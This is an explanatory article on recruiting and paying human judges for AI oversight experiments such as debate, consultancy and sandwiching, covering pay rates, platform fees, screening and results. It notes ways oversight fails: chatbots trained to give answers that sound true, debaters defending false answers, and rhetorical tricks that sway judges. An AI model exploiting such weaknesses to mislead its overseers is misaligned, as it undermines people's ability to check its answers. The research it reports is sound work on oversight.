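# Recruiting expert human judges for AI oversight experiments: cost and logistics

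## What do oversight experiments need human judges for?

AI oversight experiments test whether people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Typically, a person called the judge faces a question they could not answer alone, reads arguments about it or questions an AI system, and then picks an answer. The researchers already know the correct answer, so they can count how often the judge finds it. Researchers count their data and pay for it by the judgement, which is one judge's decision on one question.

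These experiments belong to the wider field of scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions of the term. The older, from 2016, concerns how to make good use of a limited amount of human oversight in training. The newer, from Bowman, Hyun and colleagues' *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), concerns how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The experiments face both problems. *Comprehension Audits* also reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, so for now the people who judge under them are mainly research participants.

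### From debate to sandwiching

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate, the field's best-known protocol, in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems take turns arguing for opposing answers, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes. In the paper's example, the systems debate where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska, the other Bali, and the first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and a judge who had never thought about passports can now decide.

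Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, the judge can know far less than the debaters, and Irving and colleagues showed how much less with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem takes. If the judge is a fast algorithm H that checks a single supporting argument x for a question q, it can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) holds", which make up the class NP. If an opponent can answer with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) holds", and each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the same fast judge can settle anything in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably far larger.

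Counting primes shows how this works. One debater states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. The opponent says which half, and the two repeat the process on that half until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime. Human judges are not algorithms, and the result assumes both sides play perfectly. Irving and colleagues offered the result only as an analogy.

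Their paper tested no people. The judge in its one experiment was an image classifier, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels of an image. A year later, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that only experiments on people could show whether human judges can tell which debater is honest and whether training helps them. Language models of the time could not hold a real debate, so they proposed that people play every role, with two specialists arguing and a layperson judging. They hoped that researchers might find or train "superjudges", much as forecasting research had found amateurs who beat many professionals at predicting world events.

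Ajeya Cotra proposed the other main design, sandwiching, in 2021. Non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model check the outcome. Bowman and colleagues, who ran a simplified version, use her medical example, in which people with no clinical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Clinicians then check the advice. The experts must stay out until the end because the non-experts stand in for all of humanity supervising a system that no human surpasses.

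Sandwiching is a way to test whether a supervision method, such as debate, works. Julian Michael explains the reasoning in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*: if a protocol raises non-experts to expert performance, that is some evidence that it would raise experts above their own level.

A test of debate also needs something to compare it with. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose, alongside a set of debates between people at New York University. In consultancy, one expert or AI argues for a single answer, which is right half the time. For example, a judge who has not read a short story might have to choose between two accounts of why a character lied by questioning one person who has read it. That person may be defending the wrong account, with no opponent to object.

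Consultancy represents the worst case of ordinary chatbot training, in which people rate a chatbot's answers and the training rewards whatever they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the chatbot learns to give answers that sound true. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that a consultant who must defend an answer it would never endorse may be artificially poor. A win for debate over consultancy is therefore weaker evidence for debate than it seems, unless debate also beats what the judge could do with no help or with a plain answer.

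### Who has to be an expert?

People can do three separate jobs in these studies. They can judge, they can argue a side (though AI systems now do most of that), and they can establish the correct answer, without which nobody could mark a judge right or wrong. The people available come in three grades:

- A domain expert has professional or graduate-level training in the subject of the question.
- A skilled generalist is a vetted worker whom researchers choose for reading and reasoning ability, without training in the subject.
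- A crowdworker is a member of the public who does short paid tasks through an online platform.

Oversight experiments usually need judges who know less than the system they supervise, rather than domain experts, because a judge who already knows the answer reveals nothing about whether the protocol helped. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from the results of each of their two tasks because those participants, working unaided, had outscored the model that was supposed to assist them.

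The same logic applies to recent work on scientific questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological developments that the general public is unlikely to know well, and deliberately recruited non-experts to judge debates about them. One topic was mirror life, for which biologists would have been unsuitable judges because they would already know too much about it. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged.

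A judge needs to be able to follow an argument and notice when one side has dodged a point. Irving and Askell separate this skill from subject knowledge, and note that expert political forecasters may even do worse than non-experts. In one of their few informal debates on theoretical computer science, a layperson sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater, who could not see what the judge was thinking, never corrected the mistake. In a later debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them picked the honest side. Two debates prove very little, but the improvement came from letting judges ask questions and did not require better-qualified judges. A skilled generalist is therefore the sensible choice for long transcripts and back-and-forth questioning, while a crowdworker can judge tasks that take minutes.

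Debating differs from judging because a debater has to know more than the judge. In law or physics, the debater must be a domain expert, and Irving and Askell thought suitable people might be hard to find or expensive. They also expected many specialists to be poor liars, because they have practice only in telling the truth. They suggested widening "expertise" to include hobbies, local customs and sport. Most later researchers instead created the expertise artificially, which was cheaper.

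Researchers create an artificial knowledge gap, called information asymmetry, by hiding a source text from the judge. The usual texts are science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words from QuALITY, a dataset of hard multiple-choice reading questions. Anyone who has read the story can argue like an expert about it, and no judge can know the answer in advance, because the events are invented. This setup also makes the term "expert" easy to misread. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses "expert judge" to mean a judge who has access to the story, whatever their academic qualifications.

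Experiments that hide a text from the judges can even do without domain experts to establish the correct answer. The dataset comes with labels from people who read the stories without a time limit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) could therefore use experienced freelance writers to compose the arguments, crowdworkers to judge them, and the existing labels to determine who was right. Other studies assigned these roles in much the same way.

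| Study | Who judged | Who argued | What settled the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Freelance writers | Reading-comprehension labels |
| Bowman and colleagues | Contractors from a data-labelling company | Nobody; judges questioned a model | Labels from exam and reading-comprehension datasets |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters | The same people, or GPT-4 | Reading-comprehension labels |
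| Khan and colleagues | Vetted freelance annotators | Language models | Reading-comprehension labels |
| Carro and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Claude Opus 4.5 | True and false statements that the researchers wrote |

None of the five studies recruited judges for their training in the subject of the questions, so the best-known studies provide little direct evidence of what a domain expert costs as a judge.

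Experiments need domain experts when the questions are harder than those about a short story, because someone has to determine the right answer in medicine or advanced mathematics and find exactly where a wrong solution fails. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with expert annotations that confirm a solution or locate its errors. They describe such labels as expensive and slow to produce, which is why most earlier studies checked only whether the judge chose the right answer, not whether the judge spotted the real flaw. They also doubt that success on tasks with artificially hidden information will carry over to problems that demand specialist knowledge. That doubt seems right, and it is the best reason to pay for experts.

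The judge should still be a domain expert in one case, when the system under supervision is better than the experts. Sandwiching requires someone more capable than the model to check the judges' answers. Already in early 2025, Recchia and colleagues found that expert baselines beat the best models on only some combinations of task and dataset. Where experts no longer outperform the model, they should serve as judges instead of checking the answers, because they are the most knowledgeable supervisors available. The researchers must then find another source of correct answers.

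One specialist will not always be enough. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) observes that current protocols assume a single human can judge each piece of a problem clearly and correctly. Experts are likely to disagree on hard research questions, such as how much one experiment reveals about whether an AI system is scheming. A study of such questions may have to pay several experts for each one and still not get an agreed answer.

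### Why judge time runs short

Human judges, whatever their level of expertise, are harder to experiment with than language models. A model can judge a thousand debates overnight, and if the researchers find a mistake in their instructions the next morning, they can run all thousand again with no memory of the first run. A person can judge only as many debates as fit in a working day, and remembers the ones already judged.

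Someone who has already judged a question will remember it and can't judge it afresh, so comparing two protocols on the same question takes two people. Researchers guard against this with rules of varying strictness. Parrish and colleagues never let a worker judge the same question under two conditions. Michael and colleagues allowed each person only one question per story, since a debate about one part of the plot reveals other parts. Carro and colleagues had the strictest rule and showed each participant only one debate.

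A team comparing debate with consultancy on 100 questions can use one model to judge all 200 sessions. With human judges, the strictest of these rules requires 200 people, and another 200 if a pilot shows that the instructions were confusing. The looser rules let each judge work through many questions, but the team must then track who has seen what, and it can run out of unseen stories as well as new judges. Khan and colleagues had 691 questions for their model judges, which saw every debate twice, with the order of the debaters swapped to cancel any bias towards one position. In the human experiments a story could appear only once, which left 200 questions. Those experiments still took more than a thousand hours of annotators' time.

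So the human samples stay small. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by language models.

Irving and colleagues wrote that "human time is expensive" and proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and judge most debates. But such a model has to learn from human judgements, and checking whether it has learnt them requires showing the same debates to people. Irving and Askell could not rule out that aligning a very advanced system would take thousands to tens of thousands of people, supplying millions to tens of millions of short interactions in total.

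## What does an hour of a judge's time cost?

Judges have mostly earned between $16 and $20 an hour in the debate and sandwiching studies that report a rate. Specialists can charge far more. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI models. A research team's total cost also includes platform fees, screening and tasks that take longer than planned.

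### What published studies paid their judges

The recent studies recruited judges on Prolific, a British platform where researchers pay members of the public to take part in studies. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with known opinions about COVID-19 judged claims about masks, vaccines and treatments. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy was slightly lower after consultancy. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues showed 369 people one debate each about who was guilty in a detective story. Rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. The older studies recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for very short online tasks, and Surge AI, a data-labelling company.

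| Study | Year | Source of judges | Grade of judge | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (single-turn debate) | 2022 | Mechanical Turk | Crowdworkers | About $16, if 65% of answers are right |
| Bowman and colleagues | 2022 | Surge AI | Skilled generalists | At least $20 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 2025 | Prolific | Crowdworkers | About $16, for the screening survey |
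| Liu and colleagues | 2026 | Prolific | Crowdworkers | $18, plus $0.50 for the right verdict |

None of these rates is for domain experts, and they measure different things. The Surge AI figure is the company's minimum, and the $18 is the rate for a participant who takes exactly 15 minutes. The $16 in the COVID-19 study is the rate for the survey that selected the judges, and the debates may have paid differently.

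Even so, the rates are similar for tasks ranging from a 90-second decision to a long conversation with a model. Researchers were probably following platform norms more than raising pay to attract skilled judges. Prolific recommends $12 an hour, and participants are plentiful. The COVID-19 study needed 650 survey responses and had 39,736 eligible participants. The experienced freelance writers who composed the arguments for Parrish and colleagues earned about $21 an hour, only a little more than judges did.

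### What domain experts charge

The $400 rate appears in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), a news article relaying a Bloomberg report. Recruiters also advertised $170 an hour for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. An hour with the attorney costs about as much as 22 hours with a Prolific participant paid $18 an hour.

Generalists are also expensive in this market. Mercor, a company that recruits for AI developers, offers $50 to $60 an hour in its listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, roughly three times what the debate studies paid. Applicants must be studying for a master's degree, have just finished one, or have a bachelor's degree from a prestigious institution and two or three years' experience.

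These are advertised rates, some of them maximums, for work that differs from judging a debate. The generalist, for example, writes research questions, answers and evaluation materials. Some specialists might accept less for a short, interesting study, but a research team is recruiting people who have seen these offers.

Legal expertise can also be very cheap. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models advise people who leave important facts out of a legal question. Two people with master's degrees in law, hired through a Chinese annotation service, checked hundreds of simulated consultations against real court judgments and corrected the errors. They earned $15 an hour, less than Liu and colleagues paid members of the public to read detective stories.

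### Why the same expertise has such different prices

Pay varies widely even within one profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertised rates from the public job boards of AI training companies and works out each company's median. As an aggregator, it is a better guide to the spread of prices than to the price of any one job. These were its extremes on 4 December 2026, wherever the companies were hiring:

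| Field | Highest company median | Lowest company median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

A specialist's outside earnings explain part of this. A practising attorney who spends an hour judging gives up an hour they could bill to a client, while a student usually has no such alternative. Zhang and colleagues paid 16 undergraduates $7 an hour to describe legal cases from memory. The eight law students covered 86.6% of the important details and the eight students with no legal background covered 68.1%, but both groups got the same rate because they were paid as students, whatever they knew. Advanced students are therefore the obvious source of subject knowledge for an experiment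 on a tight budget.

Competition between AI developers pushes rates up, though unevenly. For work open to US residents, AITraining.jobs found that the best-paying company typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In a settled market, workers would leave the companies that pay least and the gap would shrink. The highest rate a research team finds is not the going rate, because many qualified people are evidently working for less or have not been accepted by the companies that pay most.

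A judge's country also affects pay, but less than the Chinese example suggests. In the category that combines law, medicine and finance, median pay at the highest-paying company was 25 times that at the lowest-paying one worldwide, and 12.5 times when only roles open to US residents were counted. In the other categories, counting only those roles did not narrow the typical gap. Hiring abroad also suits some subjects better than others. A physicist in a low-wage country can judge the same physics question as one in California, but a Chinese law degree is little help in judging an American civil rights case.

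The length and security of the work also affect what pay people will accept. The Mercor listing offers 10 to 20 hours a week on the worker's own schedule, which suits someone with another job. But workers are independent contractors, and the company can shorten a project or end it early. An academic study that needs a specialist for six hours in total offers even less security, and the specialist still has to read the instructions and practise. A higher rate, or a fixed payment for preparation, is a sensible way to make up for that.

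Tedious work should also cost more, though the published studies offer little evidence of how much more. Bowman and colleagues asked each participant to answer 100 questions with a model's help and then another 100 without it, for the same flat pay. The participants worked hard, and each sent back several pages of questions and comments. Ten people are too few to prove much, but questioning a model is more interesting than reading one finished transcript after another, and a team may be able to pay less if the task is more interesting.

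### What researchers pay on top of wages

Recruitment platforms differ in whom they charge. Prolific adds its fee to the researcher's bill. On the platform's academic plan, the COVID-19 study paid $1,480 to participants in its screening survey and a further third, $493.33, to Prolific. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, took its fee out of the worker's earnings. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up to the team's first debate study, paid writers about $25.20 an hour, but Upwork kept 20%, so they received just over $20.

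The two systems cost the researcher similar amounts. For a judge to take home a wage *w*, the researcher pays *w*(1 + *f*) if a fee *f* is added to the bill, or *w*/(1 − *g*) if a fee *g* is taken from the worker. At the rates above, a judge who takes home $20 costs $26.67 on Prolific and $25 on Upwork. Comparing advertised rates without checking who pays the fee can mislead, since an offer of $20 an hour on Upwork's 2022 terms left the worker with $16.

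Researchers who hire a company to manage the whole job may not know what the workers are paid. *DOC* (2022), a paper on getting language models to write long stories, used Surge AI in two ways. For simple comparisons, the researchers set the pay at $1.20 per annotation, aiming for about $20 an hour. For an interactive experiment, they paid Surge AI $1,000 to build the task and run it with 20 workers. They expected each worker to spend 30 to 45 minutes on it, which works out to $67 to $100 per hour of a worker's time. Some of the money paid for building the task, and a larger study would spread that cost over more hours. Bowman and colleagues also left qualification, training and payment to Surge AI. Their figure of "at least $20" is what the workers received, and the researchers presumably paid more per hour.

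Screening judges adds to the cost of each hour they work. The COVID-19 study surveyed 650 people to find 68 suitable judges, at a cost of $1,973.33 including fees. Those judges completed 896 usable sessions of about 11 minutes each, or about 164 hours in total, so the survey added about $12 to each hour of judging. If the judges earned $16 an hour and Prolific charged the same fee rate on their pay, the total cost was about $33 an hour, roughly twice the wage.

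Teams can also leave applicants unpaid for some of the screening. Mercor's applicants send a résumé and talk to an AI interviewer for about three minutes before they reach a paid assessment. Each application takes little time, but a freelancer who applies for many projects and gets few of them can lose hours this way. Parrish and colleagues instead paid Mechanical Turk workers $2 for a qualification test of eight to ten minutes, and $1 more if they passed, so even those who failed earned $12 to $15 an hour.

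Idle time also lowers a judge's effective hourly pay. Surge AI's minimum covered "active work", which excludes waiting. In Khan and colleagues' interactive debates, the debating models replied to the judge's questions, and each new round took 30 to 60 seconds to generate, so a judge could spend a minute or two of a three-round debate waiting. A contractor who is paid $55 an hour for eight hours, but spends two more on applications and waiting, effectively earns $44 an hour.

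Effective hourly pay also falls when researchers underestimate how long a task takes. This happened in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study in which mock jurors on Prolific divided blame for harm involving AI systems. A first sample of 12 people took a median of 35 minutes and 37 seconds, so the researchers allowed 40 minutes and set the payment at $10, equivalent to $15 an hour. After full recruitment, the median was 48 minutes and 18 seconds, and the rate fell to $12.42 an hour. Prolific would not let the researchers raise the base payment because the rate was still above its recommended minimum.

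The mock-jury researchers had also planned to pay nothing to people who failed both attention checks, but changed their minds when they realised that the checks required more careful reading than Prolific studies usually do. Expert judging tasks carry the same risk, since honest workers can fail a hard comprehension question as easily as careless ones. Refusing to pay saves little money and leaves those honest workers unpaid for their time.

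### Paying by the hour, by the task or for the right answer

Hourly pay suits long tasks and small groups. Bowman and colleagues offered no reward for accuracy and still got careful work, partly because the researchers were in frequent contact with their ten participants. A team with hundreds of anonymous judges can't supervise them that closely, so it usually pays a fixed sum per task plus a bonus for the right answer.

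A piece rate creates a strong incentive to hurry. Parrish and colleagues paid 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if the answer was right, hoping that a low base and a large bonus would discourage guessing. A judge who spends 90 seconds on each question answers 40 an hour and, at 65% accuracy, earns 40 × ($0.15 + 0.65 × $0.40), or $16.40. A judge who guesses between the two answers at the same pace earns $14 an hour, but would earn $84 by guessing every 15 seconds.

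The bonus alone could not have prevented this. The researchers relied on catch trials, questions with an obvious answer, which made up about a tenth of the tasks. Workers lost access to the work if they scored below 60% after at least five catch trials, which happened to only 6.2% of them.

Liu and colleagues had a milder version of the problem. Their participants received $4.50 whatever they decided and $0.50 more for naming the real culprit. Since a guess would be right about half the time, reading carefully could raise their expected pay by 25 cents at most. The interface did more than the bonus to slow people down, because they had to spend a minimum time on each speech.

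Bonuses can also correct an imbalance between debaters. A false answer is harder to defend, so a flat bonus for winning would have favoured writers assigned correct answers. Parrish and colleagues instead paid writers, for each judge who chose their answer, 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was incorrect. The writers did not learn which answers were correct until the judging was over.

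An accuracy bonus requires an answer key. Experiments have one, but in real oversight nobody knows the right answer, so judges can't be paid a bonus for giving it. A study whose judges are careful only because of the bonus may overestimate how well the method would work in practice.

The follow-up study on two-turn debate shows how hard it is to get a bonus right. Parrish and colleagues wanted judges to abstain when they were unsure, as they should if a mistake would be costly. Judges moved a slider with seven positions, from full confidence in one answer to full confidence in the other, with abstention in the middle. The researchers tried two sets of bonuses:

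| Judge's response | First scheme | Revised scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Fully confident and right | +$0.60 | +$0.45 |
| Moderately confident and right | +$0.45 | +$0.40 |
| Slightly confident and right | +$0.30 | +$0.35 |
| Abstains | +$0.15 | +$0.20 |
| Slightly confident and wrong | −$0.05 | −$0.17 |
| Moderately confident and wrong | −$0.30 | −$0.33 |
| Fully confident and wrong | −$0.60 | −$0.55 |

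Under the first scheme, a judge with probability *p* of being right earns an average of 0.30*p* − 0.05(1 − *p*) dollars for a slightly confident answer. This is more than the 15 cents for abstaining when *p* is above 57%. Under the revised scheme, the threshold is 71%. The researchers, who compared accuracies in steps of five points, described the thresholds as 60% and 75%.

The first bonus scheme failed because judges were more confident than its incentives justified. The researchers paid them $5 each to explain why in a survey, and 28 replied. Some disliked appearing indecisive, and others thought the task was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. The researchers then changed the bonuses, told judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong, and promised not to disqualify anyone for abstaining often.

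Abstentions, which cost the researchers 20 cents each, rose from 7–8% of responses to 20–26%. Wrong answers fell from 17–21% to 13–14%, but right answers fell further, from 72–75% to 61–67%. Judges were not significantly more accurate on the questions they did answer.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from the money, because the new bonuses arrived together with the new instructions, which dealt directly with the reasons the judges had given. Under the first scheme, a judge who was right 60% of the time would earn $32 over 200 questions by always choosing slight confidence, and $24 by always choosing full confidence. Overconfidence would cost that judge four cents a question, which few people would notice. Telling judges plainly that they may abstain costs nothing, so a team could try that before redesigning the payments.

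## Where are judges found, and how are they screened?

Researchers have found judges on public platforms, through recruiting companies, and at their own universities. These sources reach different people and leave different amounts of vetting to the research team. Any study has to screen out careless readers, but an oversight experiment usually also has to exclude people who already know the answers. Teams now also have to watch for judges who secretly use a chatbot.

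### The main recruitment channels

The first of Parrish and colleagues' two debate studies recruited its judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), but new studies will have to recruit elsewhere. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for MTurk on 30 July 2026, according to MTurk's *FAQs*, and in August it announced that the marketplace would close on 30 September. Kauffman (2026), who used to work on MTurk full time, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers had once signed up.

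Amazon sold MTurk on speed, advertising workers at any hour of the day (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*), but customers had to do most of the vetting. They usually filtered workers by approval rating, the share of a worker's past tasks that customers had accepted. By 2025 this filter no longer worked. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same five-minute survey about drones to about 50 people on MTurk and 50 on Prolific, all with approval ratings above 98%. Based on signs such as pasted text, they suspected 83.7% of the MTurk participants of using a language model to write answers, compared with 8% on Prolific. They could not confirm individual cases, but detection errors are unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

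A team can reach the general public quickly on Prolific. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues recruited 2,500 people there on 28 July 2026 for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). They counted about 102,000 active workers in the United States, 54,000 in the United Kingdom and 13,000 in Canada. Researchers can filter this pool by education, employment and first language, but the filters rely on what participants report about themselves.

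Each extra condition also shrinks the pool. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) wanted British participants who had taken a logic test and had no professional experience of medicine or law and no knowledge of Lojban. Many people dropped out after the logic test, so after a 20-person pilot the team admitted anyone in the United Kingdom with a 97% approval rating and a computer. The team also dropped the filter against professional knowledge, although the questions were about medicine, law and Lojban.

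Upwork is slower because freelancers apply with a profile and work history, which the researcher has to read, but it is a good source of skilled generalists. For a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 116 people, nearly all of them British freelancers from Upwork. Of those who stated their education, 45% had a postgraduate degree. Sixteen had worked or trained in medicine, ten in law, and three had learned a constructed language. A general freelance pool therefore contains a few professionals by chance and hardly any rare specialists.

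A managed vendor such as Surge AI takes over the recruiting. Three of its staff recruited and managed the ten participants for Bowman and colleagues, and are co-authors of the paper. Using a vendor saves researchers work but makes the selection harder to describe and replicate. The vendor's vetting may also not be enough. Khan and colleagues kept only 21 of their 30 candidate annotators.

A university's own students and staff are the easiest people to verify, since the university knows who they are and what they have studied. Researchers can also watch them work. Xu and Malkin ran an in-person pilot with 88 student volunteers, who did not browse other websites during the survey, whereas online participants often did. The main limitation is numbers, since a department may have only a handful of doctoral students in the right subject. Some of them will also know the researchers and what result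 they hope for.

To find judges with rare knowledge, a team has to go through professional networks, such as colleagues, learned societies and mailing lists. A team that needs five fluent Lojban speakers will find them faster by asking other Lojban speakers than by filtering participants on a recruitment platform. Personal recommendations help with vetting, but they tend to bring in people who trained together and think alike, a drawback when the experiment depends on independent judgements.

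Expert marketplaces such as Mercor reach professionals in many fields and screen them before a client sees them. The screening is meant to find people who can write and check training material, which is mostly what AI developers want, rather than people who can judge debates. A physician who writes excellent exam questions may still be poor at noticing when a debater avoids a point.

### How two debate studies chose their judges

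For their single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues opened a reading test to MTurk workers with an approval rating of at least 98% and at least 5,000 completed tasks. Workers read five passages of 105 to 184 words and answered two four-option questions on each. Of the 400 who took the test, 249 reached the 90% pass mark, and 194 of those went on to judge. Test payments totaled $1,049 before platform fees, or about $5.40 per judge.

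Ten questions are too few to reliably separate good readers from average ones. With a pass mark of nine, someone who normally gets 80% of such questions right would pass 38% of the time, and someone who normally gets 95% right would fail 9% of the time.

Parrish and colleagues had screened a smaller group more thoroughly. These workers judged arguments while the writers were still producing them, and their verdicts determined the writers' bonuses. In the first stage, 140 people read a 3,500-word passage and answered 15 questions, and 77 scored above 85%. The second stage was a timed trial of the judging task, with extra catch trials. Sixty-eight people did enough of it to be considered. Fifty-seven passed by beating chance in at least two of the three versions of the task and missing no more than one catch trial, and 55 of them chose to continue.

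For the two-turn study, the team moved from MTurk to Upwork because it wanted judges who would finish a whole batch of tasks. An MTurk worker could judge one question and leave, which mattered little in the earlier study because any three workers could do the judging. In the two-turn study, the same person had to judge each question twice, before and after reading the counter-arguments. The analysis also compared each judge's answers with and without arguments, so a judge who left halfway would have been of little use.

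Parrish and colleagues received 144 applications from around the world. They asked applicants about their experience with reading-comprehension questions and set them two short writing tasks: explaining whether logic or evidence is more helpful in assessing an argument, and writing a persuasive story about their favourite fruit. A "strong hire" had to answer both, make few errors, show some reflection, and support a point with an example or anecdote.

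Fifty-six applicants met this standard. The team hired the 32 with the most relevant work experience, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and medical doctors because the study needed people who were used to weighing arguments. The opposite preference might suit a study that needs domain experts.

The 32 then judged a pilot round. They answered without a time limit, first from the arguments or quotations alone, then with up to five minutes' access to the story. The team kept the 16 most accurate judges for the main experiment.

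| Group | Platform | Applied or took the first test | Took part in the main work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn study, main judges | MTurk | 400 | 194 | 49% |
| Single-turn study, early judges | MTurk | 140 | 55 | 39% |
| Single-turn study, writers | Upwork | 112 | 14 | 13% |
| Two-turn study, judges | Upwork | 144 | 16 | 11% |

Keeping the top half of a pilot group selects partly for luck. On a 20-question test, a judge who is right 70% of the time in the long run will score 60% or less nearly a quarter of the time, and 80% or more about as often. A team that wants to rank judges, rather than just remove the worst, needs a longer trial.

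Judging skill seems partly stable, so screening for it makes sense. In the single-turn study, workers who did well in one version of the task tended to do well in the others, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.43. General aptitude tests are a weaker guide. Among the Prolific participants whom Recchia and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated with numeracy (0.25) and skill at syllogisms (0.15), but not significantly with performance on a logic puzzle or on trick questions with intuitive but wrong answers. A trial of the judging task is usually the better choice, because it also shows whether candidates understand the instructions and complete the work.

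### When a judge is too good

The two participants whom Bowman and colleagues excluded for outscoring the model came from separate groups of five. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and the other answered questions about QuALITY stories with five minutes for each. When participants worked without the model, the one excluded from the MMLU group got 84% right, while the other four averaged 57%. In the QuALITY group, the excluded participant got 89% right and the other four averaged 49%.

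The researchers could not entirely rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the pair suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

In a group of five, each person's score counts for a fifth of the average. If everyone had been included, unaided accuracy would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The model's best scores were 66% and 67%, so its lead over unaided people would have shrunk from 8 points to 3 on MMLU and from 18 to 10 on QuALITY.

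The exclusions matter less for the main finding, which was that the model's help made people more accurate. On MMLU, the remaining four gained about 18 points. Someone who starts at 84% can gain at most 16, so including the fifth person could only have lowered the average gain. The average would have been about 15 points if the model had not changed that person's accuracy, and about 13 if it had lowered it to the others' level. The group would still have improved in either case. But Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that dropping such people makes it harder to notice when a model's assistance is useless.

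The researchers could measure judges' unaided ability only late in the study, because the unaided questions came last. If they had given a short unaided test before hiring, with an upper limit on scores fixed in advance, they would not have had to remove people after seeing their results.

Screening out people who outscore the model still leaves judges who know some of the answers, and they can also distort the result. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of their 2025 paper, reanalysed the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' experiment and examined a replication that Bowman's team ran with a stronger model. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. They were most accurate when they asked it nothing. The replication showed the same pattern on MMLU, but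 neither dataset showed it on QuALITY.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. A rough calculation shows that this could account for the whole MMLU result. If participants knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25, or 57%, which is what they scored alone. If, instead of guessing, they copied a model that was right 57% of the time, as this one was when asked directly, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or 75%, which is what they scored with its help.

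The calculation assumes that the model does as well on the questions people can't answer as on the others, which is probably generous. Conversations may also run long just because the questions are hard. Still, participants could have produced these scores without catching any of the model's mistakes. Copying the model's answers would not help people supervise a model that could answer everything they could and more.

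Recchia and colleagues therefore ran new experiments on questions that few participants could answer from memory. Each question had two options, and participants estimated how likely each was to be correct before they saw any help. The 192 people recruited on Prolific were right 55% of the time at first and 71% of the time after questioning GPT-3.5. The model alone scored 75%. Half of the participants had also read arguments for both answers. The arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy but helped when the model was wrong.

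The researchers suspected that Prolific participants had not been committed enough, so for the second experiment they recruited 106 Upwork freelancers who had completed a miniature version of the task promptly and cooperatively. Each freelancer answered 48 questions over several weeks, spending about 20 minutes on online research per question and earning $17.50 for each. The freelancers first saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

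The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them. Research tended to make them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The two experiments differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of better screening, but committed and fairly well-paid judges did no better than the model they were checking.

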